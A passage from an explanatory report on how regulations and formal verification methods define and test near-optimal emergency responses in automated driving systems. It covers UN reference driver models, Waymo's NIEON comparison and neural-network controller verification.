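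The drafters know that the requirements and assessment provisions do not fully match. A UK paper of 30 September 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. A Japanese paper of 2 October on end-to-end systems, also listed there, raises the problem of reproducing a single network's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It suggests considering specific requirements for such systems.

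Two smaller disputes directly concern the choice of response. The first is whether a collision counts as a failure to meet the requirements. The draft guidance gave "collision" as an example of such a failure. A proposal summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete the example, because other people cause some collisions and others are unavoidable, for instance when someone suddenly appears in the road. This seems right, because a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. But the deletion would make a breach harder to show, since an investigator would have to establish that the ADS could have avoided the crash.

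The second dispute is about where a car stops. When an ADS can't continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually much better than stopping in a live lane, but both count as stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance group removed text about the chosen stop location in July and postponed the cases where that location contributes to a crash. In September, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to *select* one of the possible resting positions as well as attempt to reach it. That would at least make the choice a separate duty, although the summary gives no standard for choosing well.

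### Europe, Britain and Germany

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles for three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed points and automated valet parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

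Because the definition refers to "overall" risk, it sets a good-enough standard for the vehicle as a whole, not for any single response. A car could respond badly to one kind of hazard, such as a child running into the road, and still have a lower overall risk than a human driver because it never tailgates or falls asleep.

Besides setting that standard, the regulation requires manufacturers to document their safety concept and choose traffic scenarios that cover ordinary situations, critical situations and failures. Authorities then assess whether the scenarios cover the relevant hazards. The technical annexes also include an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. This figure applies to a fleet and can't be checked against a recording of one emergency.

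A 2021 draft of the EU rules, reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), asked for an "appropriate choice of trajectory and speed", which leaves room for several acceptable choices. The adopted regulation does use the language of optimisation in its definition of the minimal risk manoeuvre, which is "aimed at minimising risks in traffic". But under the same definition, the car does this by stopping in a safe condition, which leaves it little to optimise.

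Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", which means to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act leaves the safety standard to a statement of principles that ministers must write. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

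The first British aim is nearly the same as the UN's. The second compares the country's traffic with and without automated vehicles. A vehicle slightly safer than a careful driver could fail the second aim if, for example, its sudden stops led the people behind it to crash more often. Neither aim refers to the best available response, so Britain too requires a response that is good enough, and sets up a process for deciding what that means.

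Germany's road traffic act, as amended in 2021, regulates the choice of response more directly. It requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives would damage different things that the law protects, the system must consider how important those things are, ranking human life highest. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

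In the terms of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, this is a partial order. A car that must hit either a parked van or a pedestrian has to hit the van, and an engineer could check from a recording whether it did. When the choice is between two pedestrians, the act forbids certain reasons for choosing and gives no other basis for the choice. How to weigh the number of victims is also difficult. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that nobody may offset one victim against another, but thought that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.

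The German ranking also doesn't mention probability. Read strictly, it works like the strict rankings in a rulebook, so the car would accept definite damage to a van, or a definite bruise to a person, to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A court would probably read the act more sensibly, but the court would then be deciding how to weigh probability against harm. Germany's law comes closest of these to defining "best", but it only requires a design that respects a few priorities.

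### A driver made of five numbers

Engineers can test an ADS against a competent driver once that driver's behavior is specified. A reference driver model specifies it mathematically, so that engineers can compare the ADS's response with it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two such models. The regulation dates from 2020 and applies to roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to the copy published by MarkLines, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

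The regulation's central requirement is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*. Under the driver model, a crash is preventable if the modelled driver would have avoided it, and the ADS must avoid it too.

The first model divides a driver's reaction to a car cutting in from the next lane into stages. All cars wander a little, so the modelled driver ignores sideways movement until the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

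Suppose the ADS is driving at 60 km/h and a car going 30 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 8.33 metres every second until one of them brakes. The calculation below assumes the slower car stays at 30 km/h, and it ends when the two speeds match.

| Stage | Duration | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Brakes building up | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
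| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| **Total** | **2.55 s** | **16.5 m** |

The modelled driver therefore avoids the collision if the gap is more than about 16.5 metres when the other car crosses the 0.375-metre threshold, so a crash with a gap of 17 metres counts as preventable under this test. With a gap of 14 metres, the driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h, so that crash counts as unpreventable.

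This is everything that the earlier definitions of "best" lacked. Two engineers with the same recording will reach the same verdict, without a cost function and without predicting how anyone would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. The regulation also has a simpler check for cut-ins at low speed. The ADS must avoid the collision if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

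TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the relative speed *v*<sub>rel</sub>. The first term comes from the distance needed to lose that speed at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds for a delay. For the same two cars, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. That is less than 16.5 metres mainly because timing starts later, when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule also requires the intruding car's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

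The precision has a drawback, as the 14-metre case shows. Suppose an ADS has the same brakes as the modelled driver but can start braking in 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15. It can avoid the collision from any gap above about 9.5 metres. If the driver model is the only test, the ADS could hit the other car at any gap between 9.5 and 16.5 metres and still pass, even though braking at once would have avoided the crash. This range widens as the ADS's reaction time gets shorter.

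The modelled driver also never steers. In some cut-ins, braking alone would fail but the car could avoid the collision by moving towards the hard shoulder. The test still classes those crashes as unpreventable.

Another weakness of the first model is that its driver does nothing until a threshold is reached and then brakes as hard as possible, while careful people ease off earlier. The second model tries to correct this with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees instead of a plain yes or no. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One rises as the gap becomes smaller than a cautious driver would like, and the other rises as a collision becomes hard to avoid. The model brakes gently for the first and harder for the second. It may therefore prevent crashes that the first model does not, so whether a crash counts as preventable depends on which of the two official models of a competent driver an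 engineer uses.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared the benchmark models' responses with those of human drivers in recorded cut-ins, and found enough of a mismatch to question whether the models should be called "competent and careful". If a model brakes later than competent people do, an ADS can pass the test and still crash where they would not, while a model that brakes earlier holds the ADS to a higher standard than the law sets.

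The study shows that a precise specification can still fail validation. The regulation specifies what the modelled driver does, but only evidence from the road can establish that a careful driver does the same. Reference models may still be useful, because the test is repeatable and a regulator could adjust the parameters.

### An attentive driver who can be surprised

Waymo built a more detailed reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. No real person keeps that up for a whole journey, so NIEON is a harder standard to meet than the average driver.

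NIEON also differs from the UN's first model in when it reacts. The UN's model reacts after a fixed delay, but in real traffic it is often unclear when that delay should start. An oncoming car, for example, may drift and slow before it turns across your path. In NIEON, the timing depends on surprise. The modelled driver starts with an expectation, such as that the other car will wait, and reacts as evidence against it accumulates. The response comes sooner if the other car lurches into the road than if it creeps forward, because the evidence accumulates faster.

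In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested their system and NIEON on computer reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company was operating. Each took the place of a vehicle that had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the Waymo system avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the Waymo system reduced it by 93%.

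The result is good for Waymo, and an attentive human is a fair comparison. But both collision percentages are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a small number of cases. In a set of 16, the difference would be 12 crashes avoided against 10. Waymo also built the driving system, the response model and the simulation. It based the response model on data about how people behave in traffic conflicts, which helps, but modestly different reaction times in the model could change the outcome of a couple of crashes.

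A quarter of the collisions still happened. The comparison doesn't show whether those were unavoidable or whether both drivers missed a better response.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who suffered minor injuries, had run into the road from behind a tall double-parked vehicle. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at contact. The company also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver (a description that fits NIEON) would have hit the child at about 14 mph in the same situation.

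If both speeds are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

The claim, however, depends on a small difference in when braking starts. Suppose the car and the modelled human both brake at a steady 7 m/s². The car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the human needs about 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph, and that delay accounts for the entire difference in their final speeds. The delay is plausible, since people react more slowly than computers. But Waymo published the 14 mph figure without the analysis behind it, so nobody outside the company could check when the modelled driver first saw the child or how quickly it braked.

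A stronger objection is that the comparison assumes both drivers were going 17 mph. "In the same situation" means that the modelled human is already passing a double-parked vehicle outside a school at that speed when the child appears. A careful human might have slowed down before then. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby.

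A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Braking from 17 mph to 6 removes as much energy as braking from about 16 mph to a standstill. If the Waymo car had been at the same spot when the child appeared but doing 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped it before contact. The modelled human had less room to brake, but by the same reasoning would have stopped from 9 mph. So a person with ordinary reactions who was passing at 9 mph would have done better than the Waymo car did at 17. (This assumes steady braking and takes the published speeds as exact.)

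That doesn't prove that 17 mph was the wrong speed. Children usually don't run out, and judging the car's choice by the information it had means counting all the times it passes a parked van and nothing happens. But driving at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added less than 5 seconds over 50 metres. With a school beside the road and children on the pavement, it's hard to think of a reasonable cost function in which those seconds outweigh the risk, unless the chance of a child running out was extremely small.

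Waymo could reply that NIEON measures how well a driver responds to a conflict, and that other parts of its safety work deal with avoiding conflicts. That is a fair description of the model, but it also means the 14 mph figure can't be used to answer NHTSA's question.

### Beating the driver without finding the best response

Let *J* be the expected cost of an action and *G* its suboptimality gap. If an ADS does at least as well as the reference driver in the same situation, then

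$$J(a_{\text{ADS}}) \le J(a_{\text{ref}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(a_{\text{ADS}}) \le G(a_{\text{ref}})$$

The ADS is at least as close to the best response as the reference driver is, but nobody can calculate how close the reference driver is without knowing the best response. In the 14-metre cut-in, the modelled reference driver crashes at 22 km/h. An ADS that crashes at 20 km/h does better than that driver, even though an ADS that brakes at once avoids the crash.

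The inequality also holds only for one situation at a time, whereas companies report totals over many. A system that avoids 12 crashes out of 16 does better overall than a reference driver that avoids 10, but it may have crashed in a situation where the driver did not. In that situation, the driver model shows that a better response existed. A regulator who wanted to make the most of a reference driver would therefore ask for results case by case and look first at those where only the ADS crashed.

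Most such comparisons also count only collisions and injuries. A car that brakes hard for every shadow might do very well against NIEON in a set of reconstructed crashes, where braking is nearly always right, but on an ordinary road it would delay its passengers and endanger the people behind it.

The reference driver in Regulation No. 157 is easy to specify because it has almost no choices to make. Regulators could improve it by giving it a computer's reaction time, letting it steer as well as brake, and starting the comparison a few seconds earlier so that it also chooses its approach speed. A car that outperformed this driver would have less room left for improvement. But someone would have to decide which collision is worse when the driver can either brake or steer, and how many seconds of delay are justified to avoid a small risk when it can slow down in advance.

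## Can a learned controller be proved optimal, or nearly so?

A learned controller can be proved optimal, or nearly so, only after someone has specified the cost function and the model of the world, and so far only if the controller is small. Researchers have shown that the outputs of neural networks with two to twenty inputs stay close to the best action. No comparable proof seems to exist for a network that drives a car from camera images.

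An invented example is small enough to check by hand. A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle *d* metres away, with *d* between 10 and 25. The least constant braking that stops it in time is 50/*d* m/s². Suppose that this is the best response, because it avoids the collision with the least discomfort, and that a network has learned the rule

$$a = \text{ReLU}(7 - 0.2d)$$

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks. It outputs its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

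| Distance | Least braking that works | Learned braking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.00 m/s² | 5.00 m/s² | 0 |
| 12.5 m | 4.00 m/s² | 4.50 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |
| 15.8 m | 3.16 m/s² | 3.84 m/s² | 0.68 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.50 m/s² | 3.00 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |
| 25 m | 2.00 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² | 0 |

The car stops in time if braking multiplied by distance is at least 50. For the learned rule,

$$(7 - 0.2d)\,d - 50 = 0.2\,(d-10)(25-d)$$

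which is never negative between 10 and 25 metres. That proves the rule safe at every distance in the range, including distances nobody tested.

A safety proof doesn't show how close a controller is to the best response, so optimality needs a separate proof. The rule brakes harder than the best response by 7 − 0.2*d* − 50/*d*, which peaks at 0.68 m/s² near *d* = 15.8. It therefore fails a requirement to brake optimally, but meets one with a tolerance of 0.7 m/s². A rule that always brakes at 7 m/s² is also safe, but at 25 metres it exceeds the best response by 5 m/s².

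Both results depend on the assumed speed. At 11 m/s the same braking stops the car only from distances between about 15.6 and 19.4 metres.

### How software checks a network

A network with hundreds of ReLUs is too complicated for algebra by hand. Instead, a verification tool translates the network and the property into constraints, and a solver searches for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds across the whole range of inputs.

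The weighted sums inside a network are already linear constraints. A ReLU is harder because it can be on or off. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, represent this with a variable β that is either 0 or 1. If a neuron's input *x* lies between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *m*, its output *u* satisfies

$$u \ge 0,\quad u \ge x,\quad u \le x - l\,(1-\beta),\quad u \le m\beta.$$

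The constraints force *u* to equal *x* when β = 1, meaning the neuron is on, and to equal zero when β = 0. They describe the network exactly, so anything proved about them also holds for the network.

The tool finds *l* and *m* by working out the range of values that each layer can pass to the next. In the braking rule, distances of 10 to 25 metres give the neuron an input between 2 and 5, so the neuron is always on and the solver can fix β at 1. If the range extended to 40 metres, the input could fall to −1 and the solver would have to consider the neuron both on and off.

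These bounds can be too loose to prove the required limit. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and a network adds ReLU(*x*) to ReLU(−*x*). Each output can reach 1, so simple bounds allow a sum of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never both positive. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, the tool splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, the sum is *x*, and if *x* is negative, the sum is −*x*, so the sum never exceeds 1.

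### Why verification is hard

A network with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of on and off. Good bounds let a solver discard most of them in large groups, but no known method can do this quickly for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues, who tested their work on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of difficult problems.

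Confirming a violation is easy because, once the on/off pattern is known, only linear constraints remain. To see why finding one is hard, consider a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The aim is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. A network can represent the puzzle if each variable is an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For this clause it computes

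$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - A - B - (1 - C)\big)$$

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also adds each variable's distance from ½, which two ReLUs can calculate. With *k* clauses and *n* variables, the total reaches its maximum of *k* + *n*/2 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A tool that could always determine quickly whether a network reaches a given output could therefore solve these puzzles quickly too. Nobody has found a fast general method for solving them in half a century, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

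This result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. In practice, though, Schwan and colleagues found that their solver's running time rose exponentially with the number of neurons, since each neuron adds another yes/no variable.

### The controller in a moving car

So far the car has chosen its braking once and kept it constant. A real controller chooses again as the car moves, and its choices affect the situations the car meets next. Engineers call this a closed loop.

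In the closed loop, the braking rule stops the car in time from distances where a single decision would fail. At 9 metres it first brakes at 5.2 m/s², which would be too little if held constant, but it brakes harder as the obstacle gets closer, and the car stops in time.

To prove this for many starting points at once, a tool can calculate reachable sets, which contain all the states the car could occupy at each moment. Suppose the car starts at 10 m/s, between 10 and 12 metres from the obstacle, and the rule brakes at between 4.6 and 5 m/s². If the controller holds its braking constant for 0.1 seconds, the speed is then between 9.50 and 9.54 m/s and the distance between about 9.02 and 11.03 metres. The tool applies the network to this new set and repeats the calculation. If no set touches the obstacle, no car that starts in the original set can hit it.

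Tools usually store each set as a simple shape, such as a box. This box includes a car 9.02 metres away at 9.54 m/s, which can't happen because the closest cars brake hardest. Impossible states like this spread through later steps and may reach the obstacle even when no real car would. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a controller that fails this kind of check may still be safe. They also note that calculating reachable sets exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, which means no algorithm can answer every such question, however long it runs.

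Another approach divides the possible states into cells. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, distance and speed need 10,000 cells. Adding the position and speed of one other vehicle raises that to 100 million.

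A barrier certificate avoids the cells. It is a function of the state that is low at the start, high in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. For the braking rule, with *v* for speed and *s* for the remaining distance, one such function is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{2} - 7s + 0.1s^2$$

At 10 m/s, *B* starts at −10 or lower for every distance between 10 and 25 metres, and it stays constant while the car brakes continuously under the rule. If the car hit the obstacle, *s* would be 0 and the car would still have some speed, so *B* would be positive. The collision is therefore impossible. For complicated systems, such a function is hard to find, and a failed search does not show whether the system is safe.

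### A better action is a counterexample

A near-optimality requirement limits the suboptimality gap in every state. If *J* is the cost of taking an action in state *x*, and π(*x*) is the controller's choice, then for every *x* in the range

$$J(x,\pi(x)) - \min_{a} J(x,a) \le \varepsilon.$$

This looks harder to check than safety, because it seems to require finding the best action in every state first. For a fixed one-step cost, it doesn't. The controller violates the requirement if there is one state *x* and one available action *a* for which

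$$J(x,\pi(x)) - J(x,a) > \varepsilon.$$

A solver can search for a state together with an action that is better than the controller's in that state by more than ε. The action doesn't have to be the best one. In the braking example, with ε = 0.5 m/s², one violation is the state *d* = 15.8 with braking at 3.2 m/s², which still stops the car in time and is 0.64 m/s² gentler than the controller's choice.

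If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the controller is within ε of the best action everywhere in the range. When the cost and the limits on actions can also be written as linear constraints, this is the same kind of problem as checking safety, and it is still NP-complete.

### When the cost depends on later choices

A single step is a poor measure of driving because a controller can have a perfect first action and still handle the hazard badly. At 25 metres, the braking rule starts at exactly 2 m/s², so its one-step gap is zero. In the closed loop, it then brakes harder and harder, reaching 4.9 m/s² and stopping the car 10.5 metres short of the obstacle, although constant braking at 2 m/s² would have been enough.

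A tool can check a whole sequence of decisions by connecting copies of the network, one for each decision, through a model of the car. Ten decisions by a network with 100 ReLUs need up to 1,000 yes/no variables, which makes the search much larger, but the solver can still search for a starting state and a better plan together.

A different question is whether the network's *first* action is good, assuming the best possible choices follow it. A violation is now a state and an alternative plan that beats *every* continuation of the network's action. Showing that one continuation does worse than the alternative isn't enough, because another might do better. Schwan and colleagues replace the search over continuations with equations and inequalities that only the best continuation satisfies. Each limit on the system then adds another yes/no variable. Their method works for linear systems with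 a quadratic objective, where one set of conditions identifies the best continuation.

Because other road users react to the car, a better alternative has to be a strategy with a response to each possible reaction. At the York junction, the truck driver might slow down, keep going or speed up when the car starts to turn, and the car could then respond. With three possible reactions to each of ten decisions, the strategy has to cover 59,049 sequences. Proving that it works in the worst case means showing that the car has an action after which, whatever the others do, it has a next action, and so on. Computer scientists generally believe that problems with this alternating structure are harder than NP-complete ones.

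The proof also holds only if the assumed model of how people react is right.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Some of the clearest near-optimality results concern networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). At every step, MPC predicts the future over a short horizon, calculates the plan that minimizes a cost function, applies the plan's first action and repeats. That action is exactly optimal for the stated cost function, model and horizon, so a network's action can be compared with it. MPC can be slow, so engineers train a network to reproduce its actions and then try to bound the difference.

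In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate a model predictive controller (MPC) for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They designed the MPC to tolerate an error of 0.0051 in the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. They trained the network, which had about 100 neurons, on 1.6 million examples and tested it in 34,980 simulations from random starting points. It stayed within the tolerance in 99.87% of them. After allowing for sampling error, they could claim with 99% confidence that the reactor remains stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting points. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

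The network needed 3 milliseconds to compute an answer. The MPC needed 0.71 seconds, which is too slow for a model that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. But Hertneck and colleagues bound only the error in the action, not its effect on the outcome, and even a small error can cause a collision. In the braking example, a car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5 from 10 metres away hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

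In *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019) train one network to choose the action and another to produce a lower limit on the best possible cost. The chosen action's cost can't exceed the best possible cost by more than it exceeds that limit.

The braking example shows how this works without finding the optimum. At 15.8 metres, any braking *a* that stops the car must satisfy 15.8*a* ≥ 50. Suppose the second network outputs the multiplier 0.06. Multiplying both sides by it gives 0.948*a* ≥ 3, and since 0.948*a* is less than *a*, *a* must be at least 3. The learned rule brakes at 3.84, so its gap is at most 0.84. The true gap is 0.68. As long as the car checks that the multiplier is valid, a bad one only makes this limit weaker.

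Zhang and colleagues' test case was a car's chassis control, which adjusts forces on the vehicle to improve stability and comfort. The controller receives 20 numbers and plans three steps ahead. They wanted to show that the gap was at most 1, on the scale of their cost function, with a probability of at least 99%. They tested each network on 3,216 random cases, enough to support this claim with more than 99.9999% confidence. In a further 100,000 tests, the certified gap averaged 0.019 and exceeded 1 about five times, with a maximum of 1.27. The network took 0.023 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 for two commercial solvers.

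The car can also repeat the check at every step and use a backup controller when the certified gap is too large. This has the advantage of testing the action the car is about to take, not just the network's average quality, but the backup may be far from optimal. A longer version of the work, *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019), suggests two options for the backup: a conservative controller, or an ordinary solver that starts from the network's answer. In preliminary analysis, starting from that answer cut the solver's time by up to half.

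The method relies on the problem being convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable plans is also acceptable and has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Steering around an obstacle isn't convex, because a car can pass on the left or the right, but the average of those paths runs into the obstacle. The lower limit may then stay far below the best achievable cost, so even the optimal action could fail the check.

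Schwan and colleagues prove their results for every state in a region, not just for sampled states. Their system was a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. They used a network with two layers of 50 neurons to imitate an MPC that could tolerate an error of 0.1 in its control signal. The solver found a worst error of 0.073, which is within that tolerance, so the MPC's guarantees also hold for the network.

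They also compared a different network with an ordinary MPC. The network's worst error was large, at 0.24 on a signal between 0 and 1, but its actions still passed a test of whether the system keeps making progress towards its target. To pass, an action must add less to the best total cost than the current step costs. If the best plan costs 50 and the current step costs 8, for instance, the total must stay below 58, so that less than 50 remains after the step.

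This comes close to the near-optimality requirement, but its tolerance is tight near the target, where the penalty for each step is small, and loose far from it. In a driving emergency, where a single step might carry a very large penalty, the test would allow a large gap from the optimum. It is a good way to prove that a system eventually settles, but a weaker way to judge how well it responds to a hazard.

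| Work | System | Bound | Coverage | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Reactor, 2 states | Action error of 0.0051 | At least 99% of random starts, with 99% confidence | 3 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Car chassis, 20 inputs | Cost gap of 1 | At least 99% of random cases, plus a check at each step | 0.023 ms |
| Schwan and colleagues | Converter, 2 states | Cost gap below the cost of the current step | Every state in a region | 0.022–0.0275 ms |

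Research continues on faster substitutes for MPC (*Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, 2025) and on stability proofs (*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, 2025).

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers need a way to fix the controller. Suppose the car in the braking example is going 12 m/s and is 11 metres from the obstacle. The rule brakes too gently, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. Blocking the unsafe action at the last moment would not prevent the crash, because with 1 metre left the car would have to brake at 14 m/s², twice what dry tarmac allows. To stop in time, the car must begin full braking, at 7 m/s², at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle, within about a fifth of a second of the start.

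Kresse and colleagues built a repair method, ReachECO, for this problem. It calculates reachable sets forwards until one becomes unsafe, then searches for a different action that leads to a safe continuation. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again. After finding a repair, it resumes the forward check from the earliest step the change affects. Repairs for different failures can require conflicting actions in the same situation, so the method also has to find a set of repairs that don't conflict.

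Retraining would be simpler, but it changes the controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. The controllers that ReachECO repairs divide their inputs into a finite number of cells, with a single action for each, and an exact logic circuit can represent them. This structure allows ReachECO to change only selected cells, and makes the reachable sets easier to calculate than for an ordinary network.

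The method repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks: adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a car moving in two dimensions. Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always terminates, and that an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximation of the system. This is a strong safety result, but the method is designed to preserve the original behaviour, not to find the best safe action, so a repaired controller would need a new proof of near-optimality.

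### Statistical certificates

Testing on random cases scales better than exact proof because it doesn't require analysing the controller's internal workings. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines such tests with training. Its algorithm makes random changes to a network's parameters and uses the resulting scores to improve the network. The algorithm then runs the network through random simulated scenarios and uses any failures in further training. It stops when a large enough sample contains no failures. The resulting certificate gives a maximum probability of failure and a level of confidence in that figure.

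They tested the method on Humanoid, a difficult benchmark with a simulated walking figure, and certified a total reward of at least 12,240. They write that the figure never falls, but a statistical certificate allows a small probability of failure. The certified reward also doesn't bound the gap to the optimum, because nobody knows the highest reward a controller could achieve.

For driving, the usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how engineers choose the random cases. If one scene in a thousand contains a hazard, a controller could respond badly to every hazard and still choose well in 99.9% of scenes, which would satisfy a 99% guarantee. The sample therefore has to consist of hazards, and the result applies only where different kinds of hazard occur in roughly the same proportions as in the sample.

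Showing that failures are rare also takes many tests. Claiming with 99% confidence that fewer than one hazard in a million leads to a bad response requires about 4.6 million simulated hazards without a single bad response. Computers can run that many simulations, but each test of near-optimality also requires calculating a limit on how well any response could do, and that takes most of the computation.

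### From twenty numbers to a camera image

The network that Schwan and colleagues compared with the error-tolerant MPC has about 2,750 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The action network of Zhang and colleagues has fewer than 1,000. Companies rarely publish the size of their driving networks, but Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, and such models usually have billions of parameters. A network with one billion would be more than 300,000 times as large as the larger of the two verified networks.

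Verification tools can handle some much larger networks when the question is narrow. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2024, combines bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. For an image classifier, the question is typically whether small changes to a particular picture can change the network's answer. That question doesn't involve a vehicle, a sequence of decisions or a comparison with a better action. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers useful also makes it hard to be confident in them.

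Faster tools wouldn't solve the whole problem, because nobody knows how to write down the property to be proved. In the braking example, "every distance between 10 and 25 metres" is a precise set of inputs. But a driving network receives pixels, and a one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers. "Every image with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead" has no known description as a set of constraints on those numbers. Such a description would have to cover every coat, posture and kind of weather, and exclude images where the pedestrian is really a poster.

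The usual substitute is to take one photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. Engineers can define this set of images exactly, but nearly all of them show the same scene. The set leaves out relevant changes, such as the pedestrian moving half a metre or the sun coming out, because these change many pixels a lot.

Sydney Katz and colleagues tried another approach in 2021 with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained an image generator to turn the aircraft's position into a realistic view of the runway, connected it to the controller and verified the two networks together. This let them state the property they wanted to prove in terms of positions instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that the real camera's images don't differ in ways that matter.

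Engineers can also separate perception from control. They assume that the perception system measures distance to within a stated error, then verify the controller for every error up to that size. In the braking example, overestimating a true distance of 10 metres by 1 metre makes the single-decision rule brake at 4.8 m/s² instead of 5, and the car crashes. Changing the rule to ReLU(7.2 − 0.2*d*) restores the safety proof for errors of up to 1 metre. But when the system underestimates the distance, the car now brakes harder than before, and the worst gap rises from 0.68 to 1.08 m/s². If the perception system misses the obstacle completely, neither the safety proof nor the bound on the gap applies.

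## What happened when aviation built and checked an optimal collision-avoidance system?

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of aircraft systems that look up their advice in the optimal solution to a stated decision problem. Engineers specified the cost function, the model and the available actions, and a computer found the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation. Pilots would not have accepted the advice that the first optimal solution gave.

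In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, which is the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. TCAS follows many handwritten rules that are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a revision with only a few changes took nearly six years.

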